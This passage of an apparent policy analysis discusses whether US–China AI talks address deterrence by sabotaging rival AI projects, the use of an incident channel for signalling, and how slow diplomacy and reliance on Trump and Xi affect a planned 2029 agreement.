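The talks have not tested deterrence by sabotage. Neither September list contains a threat against a rival's AI project or a red line for such a project, though an unspoken threat would not appear in the lists. The term "strategic stability" comes from nuclear deterrence theory, but the two governments apply it to their whole relationship, including trade. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other how they would respond to particular actions. The two governments could use the incident channel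 for such messages, though its stated purpose is to report incidents.

Slow diplomacy is a problem for every plan that needs a signed agreement. After their first meeting in Geneva, the two countries took 28 months to agree to set up an incident channel. Progress since May has also relied heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, the same year the two countries would sign their deal under Plan A.
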